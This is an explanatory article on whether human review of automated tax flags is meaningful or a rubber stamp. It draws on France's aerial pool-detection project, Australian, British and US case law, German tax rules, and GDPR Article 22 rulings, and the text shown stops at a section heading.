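# Human Review of Automated Tax Flags: How to Tell a Real Check from a Rubber Stamp

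## How an automated flag becomes a tax demand, and where a person checks it

Tax authorities use software to compare what people declare with other records, such as employers' reports, land registers or aerial photographs. When the two disagree, the software adds a flag, which marks the return, property or claim as possibly wrong. Authorities usually tell the public that an official, the reviewer, looks at each flag before anything happens to the taxpayer.

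The value of this assurance depends on what the reviewer does. A review is meaningful when someone with the knowledge, time and power to reject the flag actually considers the case, and approval without that consideration is a rubber stamp. Courts, regulators and researchers have had to work out how to tell the two apart, often from a file that records only that an official approved. A French project for finding undeclared swimming pools illustrates the difficulty well because the tax authority, its staff, its auditors and members of parliament have all described the project in some detail.

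### From the photograph to the bill

French property tax depends on a house's notional rent, which a built-in private pool increases. Owners therefore have to declare their pools, but many do not. In autumn 2021 the national tax authority, the Direction générale des Finances publiques (DGFiP), began a trial of a system called Foncier innovant to find undeclared pools.

Pirès Beaune and Amiel (2025) describe the process in *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences*, a report for the National Assembly's finance committee. The national mapping institute photographs the whole country from the air every three years, at a resolution of 25 centimetres. An algorithm traces the outlines of pools and buildings, and another program compares them with what owners have declared. An official in the local département checks every mismatch by hand. If the pool is real and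 undeclared, the authority asks the owner to declare it, for instance through an online service called Gérer mes biens immobiliers ("manage my property"), and then charges the tax. The authority can also claim tax for past years, up to four times the annual amount, and can fine an owner €150 for failing to declare in time.

*Using and harnessing Artificial Intelligence in the cadastre* (Guegan, 2024), a DGFiP presentation, describes a further step between the tracing and the comparison. The program corrects the shape and position of each outline and assigns it to a parcel of land. A mistake here puts a pool on the wrong person's file. Pirès Beaune and Amiel report that this happens, particularly when a pool is closer to the neighbour's house than to its owner's.

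The trial covered nine départements and put 20,356 more pools on the tax roll, an increase of 5.7%. The DGFiP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude* (2022) gives the yield as €4.1 million a year plus €5.7 million for earlier years. That is roughly €200 a year and €280 in arrears for each pool. Few owners would pay an adviser to contest that amount. The authority then extended the search to the rest of mainland France, and in June 2023 it contacted more than 120,000 owners.

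### How often the flags are wrong

The published error rates come from different stages and different campaigns.

| Stage | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | More than 60% of detections are false | DGFiP, quoted by Pirès Beaune and Amiel |
| Reviewer's check, national campaign | 148,700 of 208,800 pools validated as taxable, so about 29% rejected | Guegan |
| Owner's answer, nine-département trial | More than 94% of owners confirmed that the pool was taxable | DGFiP |

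A false-flag rate above 60% is hard to reconcile with a rejection rate of 29%. If 60% of the 208,800 pools sent to reviewers had been false, only about 83,500 would have been real, and reviewers would have approved about 65,000 false ones. A more mundane explanation is that the 60% figure covers raw detections before another filter removes the obvious mistakes, or that it includes later searches for other kinds of building. Neither document explains the gap.

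The owners' answers are the best evidence in the French case that somebody was looking at the photographs and not just approving every flag. If 60 of every 100 flags are false, and 94% of the owners who receive a letter agree that their pool is taxable, then reviewers can have let through only two or three false flags, even if they passed all 40 true ones. They would have rejected the other 57 or so. This calculation combines figures from different years, and some owners may have agreed because €200 was not worth an argument. The DGFiP also does not divide the remaining owners, up to 6%, into those who objected and those who never replied.

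The national total is less helpful. Trescher (2025), in *L'appréhension de l'intelligence artificielle par la fiscalité française*, reports that the authority identified 122,533 owners of taxable pools. A DGFiP presentation lists 122,500 pools due for tax in 2024, and the parliamentary report says more than 120,000 owners were contacted. If the number of letters really matched the number of taxed pools, hardly any owner's answer would have changed the outcome. More probably, the same figure has been used for several stages.

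The DGFiP chose to accept a high rate of false flags. It told Pirès Beaune and Amiel that a stricter setting would have missed untaxed pools, which it thought unfair to owners who pay, and that officials reject the false flags before the authority takes any action. The software can mistake a farm tarpaulin or solar panels for a pool or a roof. In the overseas départements, blue roofs caused so much confusion that the authority delayed the launch. *Que peut l'IA pour l'action publique* (Gourlet, 2024), a case study by a researcher at Sciences Po, suggests that the training material was also rushed. The head of the land registry office told the researchers that his team and a contractor had built the catalogue of taxable and non-taxable pools in barely two months.

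So the detection system depends on the reviewer. By the authority's own figure, most flags would lead to unfounded letters without that check.

### The people who do the checking

The Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, found in *L'intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024) that the system picks up more possibly undeclared buildings than the land registry's surveyors did, but with a larger margin of error, and so leaves staff with more cases to verify. Yet the project had won its funding with a plan to save 300 full-time posts. The authority's data for 2022 showed no posts saved and included no explanation.

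Surveyor numbers were falling in any case, from 1,156 full-time equivalents at the start of 2015 to 816 ten years later. Pirès Beaune and Amiel observe that surveyors took on the new verification work while already short of staff. Unions told the two that the job could shrink to checking things on a screen, and that local tax commissions could lose the surveyors' expertise. The MP Christophe Barthès made a related complaint in *Foncier innovant*, a written question to the finance minister in 2023. He pointed out that surveyors had worked from the same aerial photographs since 1998, but had interpreted them using what they remembered of the places shown. Such knowledge directly affects the quality of review, since someone who has seen the place knows that a blue rectangle in a photograph is a tarpaulin. The ministry replied that site visits require the owner's presence and permission, that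 photographs are cheaper and less intrusive, and that surveyors would keep their tax work.

The tax office in Puy-de-Dôme told the rapporteurs that its property-tax teams were reluctant to use the tool at first but then found that it saved them significant time. The Cour des comptes, however, cites a 2023 survey of 7,800 DGFiP staff in which 85% were dissatisfied with the use of AI. That survey is weak evidence about pool checks because it covered AI at the authority in general and was run by a union, Solidaires, which has an interest in protecting jobs. It would be more useful to know how long a reviewer spends on each flag and how often a second official looking at the same photograph disagrees, but Pirès Beaune and Amiel give neither figure.

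### Flag, decision and demand

A flag has no legal effect on its own. A decision is the authority's conclusion that a particular person owes tax on a particular thing. A demand is the notice requiring that person to pay a stated amount. In the pool project, these came many months apart. The national search began in autumn 2022, the letters went out in June 2023, and the DGFiP expected the tax to take effect in the 2024 bills.

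The letter to the owner falls somewhere between a flag and a demand, and sources describe it differently. Pirès Beaune and Amiel describe it as an invitation to put the file in order. The Connexion's *French property tax fraud*, an article for English-speaking residents of France, describes it as notice that more tax is due. An owner who takes the letter for a bill may not realise that there is anything to answer.

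Along this path a person may act at four points: choosing whom to investigate, confirming the facts, approving the demand, and hearing an objection.

Foncier innovant covers every parcel in a département, so people have little to choose. Their main choice is how many false flags to tolerate, and it applies to everybody at once. For ordinary tax audits, the DGFiP uses a data-mining programme called CFVR, which searches tax files for inconsistencies and for patterns that resemble known fraud. Trescher reports that 32 people with this tool now select half of the business audits and 30% of the audits of individuals, compared with about 500 people in 2018. The Dutch tax authority's sorting of returns also belongs to this selection stage. The French data protection authority accepted CFVR on the basis that it would never schedule an audit automatically, or produce a decision binding on a taxpayer.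 But Trescher also notes that the DGFiP has extended CFVR so that it can send taxpayers requests for information automatically. A taxpayer whose figures do not match may therefore hear from the DGFiP before any official has looked at the case, whereas a pool owner flagged by Foncier innovant hears from it after an official has looked.

The authority holds the number of CFVR files steady, although the algorithm could propose more. In the view of the Cour des comptes, the authority cannot do the same with undeclared property, because equality before the tax law obliges it to pursue every case it finds. The number of cases pool reviewers must check therefore depends on how many the software flags.

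When the DGFiP promises a systematic check, it is referring to the step where officials confirm the facts. Part of this check is visual and quick, but the rest is legal, because an artificial pool counts as built, and so taxable, only if it is fixed to the ground and cannot be moved without being demolished. An aerial photograph often cannot show whether a pool meets these conditions. Pirès Beaune and Amiel conclude that looking at the image is not enough and that officials often need to talk to the owner.

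The arrears depend on when the builder finished the pool, but an aerial photograph shows only that it existed on the day of the flight. Neither the DGFiP nor Pirès Beaune and Amiel mention an official who checks the amount before the bill goes out. A check may be unnecessary when the owner has supplied the date and the rest is arithmetic. But the authority's record with housing tax gives some reason for care. In 2023 it issued housing-tax notices based on owners' declarations in Gérer mes biens immobiliers, the same online service that pool owners use. About 16,500 minors received one, as Pirès Beaune told the finance committee in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 129* (2025), and the state bore €1.4 billion in cancelled housing taxes for that year. The rapporteurs could not establish how much of that sum was due to the new service.

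A taxpayer can object by replying to the letter, before any tax is due, or by making a formal complaint after the bill. The reviewer who approved the flag may read the reply, or a colleague may read it with the reviewer's conclusion already on the screen. Either way, the official now has information that was missing at the earlier check, which may or may not affect the decision.

A real check at one of these points doesn't show that there is one at another. A reviewer may study the image carefully and correctly find a pool, and the authority may still bill the wrong year or ignore the owner's proof that the pool is taken down every September. An appeals officer who reads every objection closely does nothing for people who paid a mistaken bill without objecting. Even within the same project, "check" means different things. The DGFiP's *Ajout des formes « vues du ciel » au plan cadastral* (2025)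 describes a "human analysis" before newly detected buildings, about 280,000 objects in a third of the départements, go onto the land registry map. The official there decides whether a shape is missing from the map, not whether anybody owes tax on it.

General promises of human control therefore guarantee very little. A Sénat report of April 2024 on AI in taxation and benefits, by Didier Rambaud and Sylvie Vermeillet, states the principle that AI may propose but never decide. An authority could claim to follow this principle by placing one official at any of the four points.

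### Fair procedure and correct tax

The rules for how an authority must treat a person before deciding against them are called procedural fairness, or in some countries natural justice. The authority should tell the person what it believes and why, and let them answer while the answer can still affect the decision. Whoever decides should have no stake in the result, keep an open mind, and actually consider the answer. The person should then receive reasons, although legal systems differ on how full these must be and when the law requires them.

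For the pool owner, this means a letter that identifies the supposed pool, enough time to reply, an official who reads the reply, and an explanation if the authority taxes the pool anyway. A reviewer who always sides with the software fails the owner, even if the reviewer has no personal interest in the case. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

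Whether the procedure is fair is a separate question from whether the tax is correct. An owner with a sunken concrete pool may owe the tax but receive the bill without warning, which is bad procedure. Another owner may have a pool that stands on the lawn and can be taken down in an afternoon. If an official listens patiently to that owner but misunderstands the rule and taxes the pool, the tax is wrong even though the procedure was fair. The fact that 94% of owners confirmed their pools is evidence about whether the tax was correct, but it is almost no evidence of how the authority treated the other 6%.

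### What each side has at stake

The tax authority's problem is volume. The property declaration campaign of 2023 alone covered 71.4 million premises, and the number of staff who work on tax audits has fallen by nearly 20% since 2015, according to an Assemblée nationale report of July 2026. Software brings in money that the remaining staff might never have found. The official *Bilan du contrôle fiscal 2025* (2026) credits data mining with more than €2.8 billion in tax and penalties put up for collection, against €2.5 billion the year before. Critics in parliament doubt that this makes up for the lost posts. In a 2026 finance committee debate at the Assemblée nationale, one speaker cited the auditors' finding that data matching produced 44% of audits but less than 14% of the sums assessed. Still, an authority that had to hold a full hearing over every suspected pool would soon stop looking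 for them, and the owners who declared their pools would go on paying for those who did not. A quick check can also be a real one, since a trained official can probably tell a tarpaulin from a pool in a few seconds.

Taxpayers worry about having to disprove a machine's guess, and Gourlet lists this reversal of the burden of proof among the concerns that the project raised. Once the letter arrives, the owner has to show that the pool is movable, belongs to a neighbor, or did not exist three years ago. Some owners acted in good faith because a builder had assured them that the pool would not be taxable. The owner did not draw the outline and does not know how many false flags the authority chose to accept. The authority also holds any record of what the reviewer looked at.

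## When tax law requires a person to decide, and when it does not

The quality of a review matters in court only if the law required one. Where a statute lets a computer issue a notice or set a penalty, proving that no official looked at the flag does not show a defect in the procedure, though the taxpayer can still argue separately that the tax is wrong. A taxpayer who suspects a rubber stamp must therefore first find a rule that requires a person to decide.

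A tax authority's promise of human checks may not legally require a person to decide. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, publishes a charter of standards for its dealings with the public, but statute describes these only as standards it aspires to. Taxpayers cannot enforce them in the tax tribunals, according to *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration* (Nathwani, 2024), a discussion paper for a committee of the Institute for Fiscal Studies. The charter might support a claim in judicial review, where a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, but Nathwani regards that as unsettled.

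More often the rule comes from a few words in a statute. Parliament may give a power to "an officer", or require that someone be "satisfied" of a fact or form an "opinion" before the power can be used. Courts have disagreed about how much human thought such words require.

### Australia: a letter that its sender had not read

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) A$1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in interest for paying late. His accountant asked the ATO to cancel all the interest. The request went to a Mr Celantano in the Hobart office, who had the power to grant it, although he believed anything above $75,000 needed a more senior official's approval.

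After speaking to Pintarich and the accountant, Celantano entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner and sent it from another office. Celantano did not read it before it went out. In the letter, the ATO agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Pintarich gave his bank a copy, borrowed the money and paid on time. The ATO later told him that it had sent the letter in error, and in May 2016 it cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

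Pintarich argued that the ATO had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again. The Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with him that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a conclusion that someone has reached through a mental process and an outward act expressing that conclusion. Celantano gave evidence that he had reached no conclusion about the interest, and nobody else had considered it, so the letter did not amount to a decision to cancel it.

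Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the official was doing the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would take the outward act for a decision. Pintarich would have won on that test, because Celantano had authority, was dealing with the request at issue, and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter and signs the typed copy without checking it for mistakes, and nobody would let the agency disown that letter. He also thought that the legal idea of a decision had to change as agencies handed whole decisions over to machines.

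The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought that a letter would seldom differ from what the official intended. Kerr doubted this, and he seems right, because it is quite ordinary for an official in a large tax office to fill in fields and never see the finished document.

The ruling has limits. Both sides had accepted that the ATO could cancel the interest only by making a decision, and the majority treated its two elements of a decision as a general description that might not fit every legal question. Parliament can also set a different rule. Kerr pointed to the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which expressly lets computer programs make decisions that count as the agency's own.

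In *Pintarich*, the lack of thought helped the authority, which was not bound by its own letter. A taxpayer whose file was flagged could try to use the same argument against the authority, saying that a demand is not a decision if it came straight from a flag that no official had considered. But it would be hard to prove that no official had considered the flag. The Federal Court of Australia knew what Celantano had been thinking because the ATO called him to testify about it, and an authority that is defending a demand has no reason to do the same.

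The case is also of limited help with careless reviewers. Celantano had not thought about the interest at all, whereas a reviewer who glances at a flag and clicks "approve" has reached a conclusion of a sort. The trial judge thought more was needed, and that the official had to consider the request and the reasons given for it, then decide whether the statutory grounds applied. The majority relied on his findings but did not have to decide how little thought would be enough.

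### The United Kingdom: from "an officer" to "HMRC"

The British dispute began with small penalties for filing tax returns late. Under section 8 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, "an officer of the Board" may give a person notice to file a return. Without a valid notice, a person has no duty to file and so can't be penalised for filing late. HMRC had long used computers to issue these notices in bulk, and taxpayers began to question whether an officer had issued them.

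Some taxpayers have had penalties overturned because the law required an officer to act. In 2017 a judge of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, held in *Khan Properties* that a company's penalty was invalid because a computer had issued it and the statute gave that power to an officer. The following year the same tribunal cancelled the late-filing penalties of Nigel Rogers and Craig Shaw because HMRC had not shown that an identified "flesh and blood" officer had given either man his notice to file a tax return.

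HMRC appealed, and the Upper Tribunal restored the notices in *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Rogers and Shaw* (2019). The judges held that section 8 requires a notice to go out under the authority of an HMRC officer but does not require HMRC to identify that officer. A notice from a police constable would be unlawful, but a computer could issue a lawful one under the authority of HMRC officers.

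According to HMRC's evidence, a team of officers writes the criteria for deciding who must file. Computers search the database for people who meet them, and a few officers check a sample of 200 cases by hand. HMRC sends the digital notices itself and pays a contractor to post the paper ones. No officer had picked out Rogers or Shaw, but the Upper Tribunal thought it enough that officers had decided on the criteria.

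Under this reasoning, the human decision comes earlier, when officials choose a rule that the computer then applies to everybody. The 200 checks show whether the search is working, but they don't protect a person outside the sample whose record is wrong. That may be tolerable for a notice to file, since the criteria are definite and the immediate burden is filling in a form. It would be much harder to accept for something like the French pool flags, most of which were false, because an official who approved the system's settings would also be approving many mistakes.

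On 31 October 2019, before the tribunal heard the case, a Treasury minister announced legislation to put HMRC's use of automation "beyond doubt", for the past as well as the future. The resulting provision, section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, allows HMRC as a body to do anything that an officer can do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same legal effect. Its listed examples include notices to file, tax assessments and certain penalties. The section applies as if it had always been law, except for taxpayers who had won on the point before 11 March 2020 and whose victories still stood. Lauren Redhead of Pinsent Masons, the law firm that represented Rogers and Shaw without charge, had predicted that the reform would make the distinction between "an officer" and "HMRC" largely redundant.

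Peter Marano lost his case against HMRC because of section 103, which Parliament passed while the case was under way. Ministers had presented the section as a clarification that would change nothing for taxpayers. HMRC had charged Marano £574,422 in 2017 for failing to file his 2012–13 return on time, and he challenged it to prove that an officer had been involved. The Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) recounts that HMRC produced a microfiche record and a screenshot, but no evidence about any officer. The First-tier Tribunal inferred that officers must have authorised the program, reasoning that otherwise someone had hacked the computer or it was writing its own instructions. The Upper Tribunal called this speculation, and would have found for Marano under the test in *Rogers and Shaw* if section 103 had not been passed.

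The Court of Appeal agreed. HMRC no longer has to prove that an officer took part, only that the notice came from HMRC, which Marano did not dispute. The judges thought the exception for taxpayers who had already won confirmed this reading, because those taxpayers would not need an exception if HMRC still had to prove an officer's involvement.

The scope of section 103 is less clear. Lady Justice Asplin wrote that it "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". But both sides had agreed that HMRC's computers do not make decisions themselves, and she had already said that the court was not considering whether the section would permit a process with no human involvement. Her remark therefore did not decide a disputed point, and a later court could take a different view. For now, a British taxpayer gains little by showing that no officer chose to send a routine notice.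 A taxpayer whose penalty came from a machine-learning system, which finds its own patterns in past data, would have an untested argument.

### Germany: a flag that brings in an official

The German Fiscal Code (*Abgabenordnung*) sets out in advance which work can be automated and which requires an official. Section 155(4) lets tax offices issue assessments fully automatically unless something in the case calls for an official. Section 88(5) lets them use risk management systems to decide which returns need a closer look, subject to minimum conditions. These include having officials examine the cases the system selects, as well as a random sample.

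A German taxpayer whose return passes the system without a flag cannot complain that no person read it. Once there is a flag, the Code requires an official to examine the return, which is the rule that Marano lacked. The random sample lets officials look for mistakes among returns that the system would have let through. Neither requirement guarantees a meaningful review. An official might comply literally with section 88(5) by opening the file and agreeing with the software, and a court would then have to decide whether this was an examination.

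The flag also does not prove that more tax is owed. In *An Erroneous Determination by an AI-Driven Fiscal Program* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), scholars from different countries answer the same hypothetical case. A data-mining program flags a Mrs Lupin for possible fraud, and the tax authority demands more tax and a penalty but cannot explain why. The German contributors, Cristina Fraenkel-Haeberle and Charlotte Langer, write that a tax court would not accept the flag as sufficient justification. The court would require the authority to set out its reasoning and calculations, and would examine Mrs Lupin's finances itself. If the authority accused her of fraud, the flag would have no value as evidence.

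In other countries, a taxpayer may be able to rely on a general principle instead of a specific tax rule. According to Stefano D'Ancona in the same collection, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has set out the principle that an algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision that significantly affects somebody. A person must be able to check the result and reject it. The court drew on Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

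Xixin Wang reaches a similar result for China by analogy. Chinese law requires officials to review recordings from electronic monitoring equipment, such as traffic cameras, before using them to punish anyone, and Wang argues that a tax authority must likewise review a flag before it imposes a penalty. The analogy is sensible, and the need for a human check is, if anything, greater in the tax case, because a fraud flag is an inference from data rather than a recording of an event.

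### The United States: a penalty that nobody has to approve

Section 6751(b) of the US Internal Revenue Code requires a supervisor to approve most penalties in writing, but it exempts any penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

Craig and Maria Walquist left some of their pay off their 2014 tax return. Fox Rothschild's *Tax Court Holds That Supervisor Approval Requirement Does Not Apply to Penalties* (2019) describes how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found the omission by using a computer to match the return against other documents. The IRS sent them a letter giving them 30 days to respond. When they did not reply, it issued a formal notice of the tax due and a penalty, which no examiner had worked on and no supervisor had approved.

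Calculating the penalty required only arithmetic. It is 20% of the underpayment and applies when the understatement of tax exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct amount. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Supervisory Review Not Required for Substantial Underpayment Penalty* quotes the Tax Court's reasoning that the penalty fell within the plain words of the exception because a program had determined it mathematically without a human examiner. The Tax Court has since applied the exception to a different penalty, under section 6699, in *ATL & Sons Holdings, Inc. v. Commissioner*.

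*Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019) was a poor test of the issue. According to Tax Notes' summary of the ruling, *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty*, the court dismissed the couple's case because they had not pursued it properly, and fined them $12,500 for repeatedly making frivolous arguments. The judges probably heard no serious argument for a narrower reading of "automatically calculated". Even so, it is hard to see what the phrase would cover if not this penalty.

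The exception creates a perverse incentive for the IRS to keep people out of penalty decisions. Suppose the IRS, out of caution, had an employee look at each flag before the first letter went out and decide whether to propose a penalty. The exception would no longer apply, because the program would not be acting alone. A supervisor would have to approve each penalty, and if the approval was missing or late, the taxpayer could ask a court to cancel the penalty. The IRS avoids both the work and the risk by leaving the employee out.

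There is still a reasonable case for exempting automatically calculated penalties from supervisor approval. Congress introduced the approval requirement to stop examiners from threatening penalties as a bargaining chip, and that risk does not arise when a computer applies a flat 20%. If the calculation is correct, a supervisor could do little except sign it. But the penalty depends on more than arithmetic, because American law excuses taxpayers who had reasonable cause for a mistake and acted in good faith. A program that matches documents cannot determine whether they did.

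Final regulations published in the Federal Register (2024) address part of the problem. They took effect on 23 December 2024 and limit the exception to penalties that an IRS program proposes without human involvement. If the taxpayer responds to the computer's notice and challenges the penalty, the exception no longer applies because an employee is then working on the case (EY, 2025).

A taxpayer can bring a person into the case by objecting, which is useful for anyone who reads the letter, understands it and replies in time. Those who stay silent get no human review. The Walquists did so while disputing the tax system itself, but other people will have moved house or not realised they could challenge the letter. The regulations also leave the original incentive in place, because the IRS still gains nothing legally by having someone look at a flag before the taxpayer objects.

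Under the German rule, by contrast, an official must examine any flagged case, and the tax office cannot avoid this duty by automating more. It is better suited to catching false flags because it does not depend on the taxpayer noticing the mistake first.

### How much should a computer be allowed to decide?

Tax authorities have good reasons to want broad powers to automate. In a technical note of October 2019, HMRC argued that individual decisions in routine cases would be impractical, expensive or unnecessary, because legislation or published guidance already determines the answer. For example, Parliament has set both the deadline for a British tax return and the fixed £100 penalty for missing it, so an officer who reviewed the case could add nothing and might make a mistake. A computer also treats identical cases identically. If every taxpayer could demand proof that a named official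 had authorised a notice, HMRC would spend public money proving something that rarely affects what anyone owes.

Nathwani accepts most of this and supports wider automation, including artificial intelligence, but he is concerned about decisions that involve judgement. For instance, HMRC must reduce some penalties to reflect the quality of a taxpayer's disclosure, and other powers depend on an officer having an opinion or a reason to believe something. Conventional software handles such powers badly because a programmer would have to foresee and weight every relevant fact. A machine-learning system can learn the weights from past cases, so it could take over decisions that used to need an officer.

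Nathwani thinks this would change who is really deciding. When an officer reviews the output of a system nobody can interpret, the officer can only guess why the system reached its result, even though the decision carries the officer's name. Nathwani also doubts that section 103 covers this, partly because of Lady Justice Asplin's remark and partly because it is debatable whether a computer can hold an opinion.

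Nathwani therefore proposes that Parliament, after a public debate, expressly authorise HMRC to use artificial intelligence and attach safeguards that taxpayers can enforce. HMRC would have to tell people when it had used AI to make a decision that directly affected them, and explain the result in their case. It would test systems before and after introducing them and audit them every year. The law would also list uses that are never allowed. If ministers would not accept a special tax statute, his second choice is a new charter with binding obligations instead of aspirations.

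Nathwani's main argument for acting early is that a faulty system can repeat its mistake across the country before anyone notices, while a biased official can decide only so many cases. He cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly recovered A$746 million from 381,000 people. In a follow-up article, Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration* (2025), he concedes that Robodebt did not technically involve artificial intelligence. The example is still a good one, but it suggests that the safeguards should cover ordinary software too. Nathwani says they would suit such software equally well, although his recommendations do not discuss it specifically.

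Nathwani is unusually sceptical of human review as a remedy. Officers who only skim the system's decisions may drift into agreeing with them. If they examine every decision thoroughly, the authority pays for the same work twice, and the officers bring back the inconsistency that automation was meant to remove. He prefers periodic audits of past decisions, alongside other protections.

That argument holds only if the system is accurate enough to replace the official. The French pool detector was not that accurate, so the officials who rejected its false flags were not duplicating its work. Audits after the event would have come too late to spare owners unfounded letters. Thorough review looks wasteful only when the software is almost always right, and an authority has to show that it is before removing the reviewer.

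HMRC has seen less urgency. Nathwani's June 2025 article in Tax Adviser reports HMRC's view that automated decisions by AI were still a few years away. HMRC was using AI mainly to assess risk, including to help choose cases for investigation. Members of an advisory committee that oversees HMRC's standards heard that many of the proposed precautions, such as extensive testing, were already in place. But HMRC had not published them, and taxpayers cannot enforce internal precautions.

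As of 2026, a British taxpayer in Mrs Lupin's position would do better to complain that she was given no reasons than that no official made the decision. Gordon Anthony, who covers the United Kingdom in the same collection as Zußner and Wang, expects a court to quash her demand because fairness requires an authority to explain a penalty. He does not rely on any rule that a person must have made the decision.

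## The European test: when human involvement counts

Tax statutes seldom define how much an official must do to review an automated flag, but European data protection law comes closer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which Italy's Council of State drew, covers banks, employers and tax authorities. Much of Europe's law on rubber-stamping developed from this article, often in disputes over loans and taxi work.

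### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 applies when an organisation has made a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict something about an individual, such as their reliability or behaviour.

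Such a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if the person has not objected. The most important exception for a tax authority is a national law that permits the decision and contains suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring tax fraud as a possible reason for such a law.

A tax assessment plainly has legal effects, so the argument is usually about the word "solely". In guidelines last revised in 2018, European data protection regulators rejected the literal reading, under which a single click by an official would take any decision outside Article 22. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), quotes their warning in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture".

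Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the computer's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement. A tax agency can show the reviewer's authority and competence with a job description and a training record. It is much harder to prove that the reviewer considered the data, because that depends on what happened with a particular file.

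### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German agency that uses statistics to score how likely people are to repay loans, and passes the scores to banks. A bank employee then decides whether to lend. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her score. SCHUFA told her little, arguing among other things that the lenders made the decisions.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed on 7 December 2023, holding that the score was itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court reported that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The bank employee's involvement made no difference, even though the bank was formally free to lend.

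The Court wanted to close a gap in protection, as the Leiden legal scholar Çapkurt explains in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (2025). The GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. If the bank had made the only decision, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

Within a tax authority, the software and the reviewer belong to the same organisation, so the gap is smaller, but the main reasoning still applies. If reviewers approve nearly every flag, a court could treat the flag as the decision and the approval as a formality. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the review is a formality, because careful reviewers will also approve nearly every flag when the software is nearly always right. The French pool project would be an easier case, because officials rejected so many flags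 that the software cannot have decided the outcome.

Çapkurt concludes that nobody can apply the test without knowing how a score influences the person who receives it. The German court gave the Court of Justice that information, but a taxpayer seldom has it.

### Two routes for a Dutch tax return

The SCHUFA ruling worried the Dutch finance ministry. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, uses software to choose which returns an official should examine, and no Dutch tax statute specifically permitted decisions based on profiling. The ministry asked the state advocate, a private law firm that advises the government, and then the AP whether it needed new legislation. The AP replied on 10 October 2024 in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*. It did not investigate how officials actually worked, so it relied on the ministry's description of the process.

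The software checks every income tax return against selection rules. If no rule applies, the software issues an assessment without anyone reading the return, a route known as the green lane. If a rule applies, the software flags the return, and an official may examine it before the assessment goes out.

Many of these rules rest on generalisations, for example that first-time homeowners often make mistakes. The AP classes this as profiling, because the system applies an assumption about a group to a person without knowing whether it is true of them. The system also profiles everyone whose return passes, since it rates them as low-risk. Whether a rule counts as profiling depends on its purpose. Selecting returns above a certain amount is profiling if the reason is that errors are common there, but not if the reason is that the law sets a different rate at that amount.

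The Dutch act that implements the GDPR lets public bodies make solely automated decisions, but not ones based on profiling. So the AP had to work out for each route whether the profile influenced the tax bill.

The AP found that in the green lane, the profile determined only that no official would look at the return. The bill was based on the taxpayer's own figures and on facts supplied by banks or employers. The assessment is therefore a solely automated decision, but not one based on profiling, and Dutch law permits it.

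On the other route, whether Article 22 applies depends on what the official does with the flagged return. The official must at least check whether the assumption behind the flag holds for this taxpayer. If the rule picked out a first-time homeowner, the official must check whether this homeowner made a mistake. Any correction then rests on facts the official has found, including facts unrelated to the flag, so the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 does not apply.

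That reasoning fails if the official's review is only a formality, because the assumption then remains untested and the profile alone determines the outcome. The AP gives the example of home visits. If in practice the computer alone selects who receives one, and the official does not know how the selection rule works, the decision is solely automated, and it is unlawful unless a specific statute allows it.

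| What happens to the return | What determines the outcome | Position under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| No flag, automatic assessment | The taxpayer's return and known facts | Solely automated, but Dutch law permits it |
| Flag, and an official tests the reason for it | The official's findings | Outside Article 22 |
| Flag, and an official approves it without a real check | The profile | Solely automated, and unlawful without a specific statute |

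The Belastingdienst can send out an assessment that nobody has read, because the bill is the one the taxpayer's own return implies. It cannot send out one that an official has only pretended to check, because a guess about people like the taxpayer may have changed the bill.

The green lane still needs legal safeguards. The Dutch implementing act let each public body devise its own, which the AP considers invalid because the law is supposed to impose them on the body. The AP relies instead on the General Administrative Law Act, which requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions and allows people to object.

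That act also lets the Belastingdienst skip a hearing before it issues a bill, but only if a later objection can completely undo the harm. The AP infers that the software must send some cases to an official even when no fraud rule applies. An example is an unexpected and relatively large bill, due at short notice, that could force the taxpayer into steps a refund would not reverse. The system should also look for mistakes taxpayers have made to their own disadvantage, not only for underpaid tax.

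### Is being selected already a decision?

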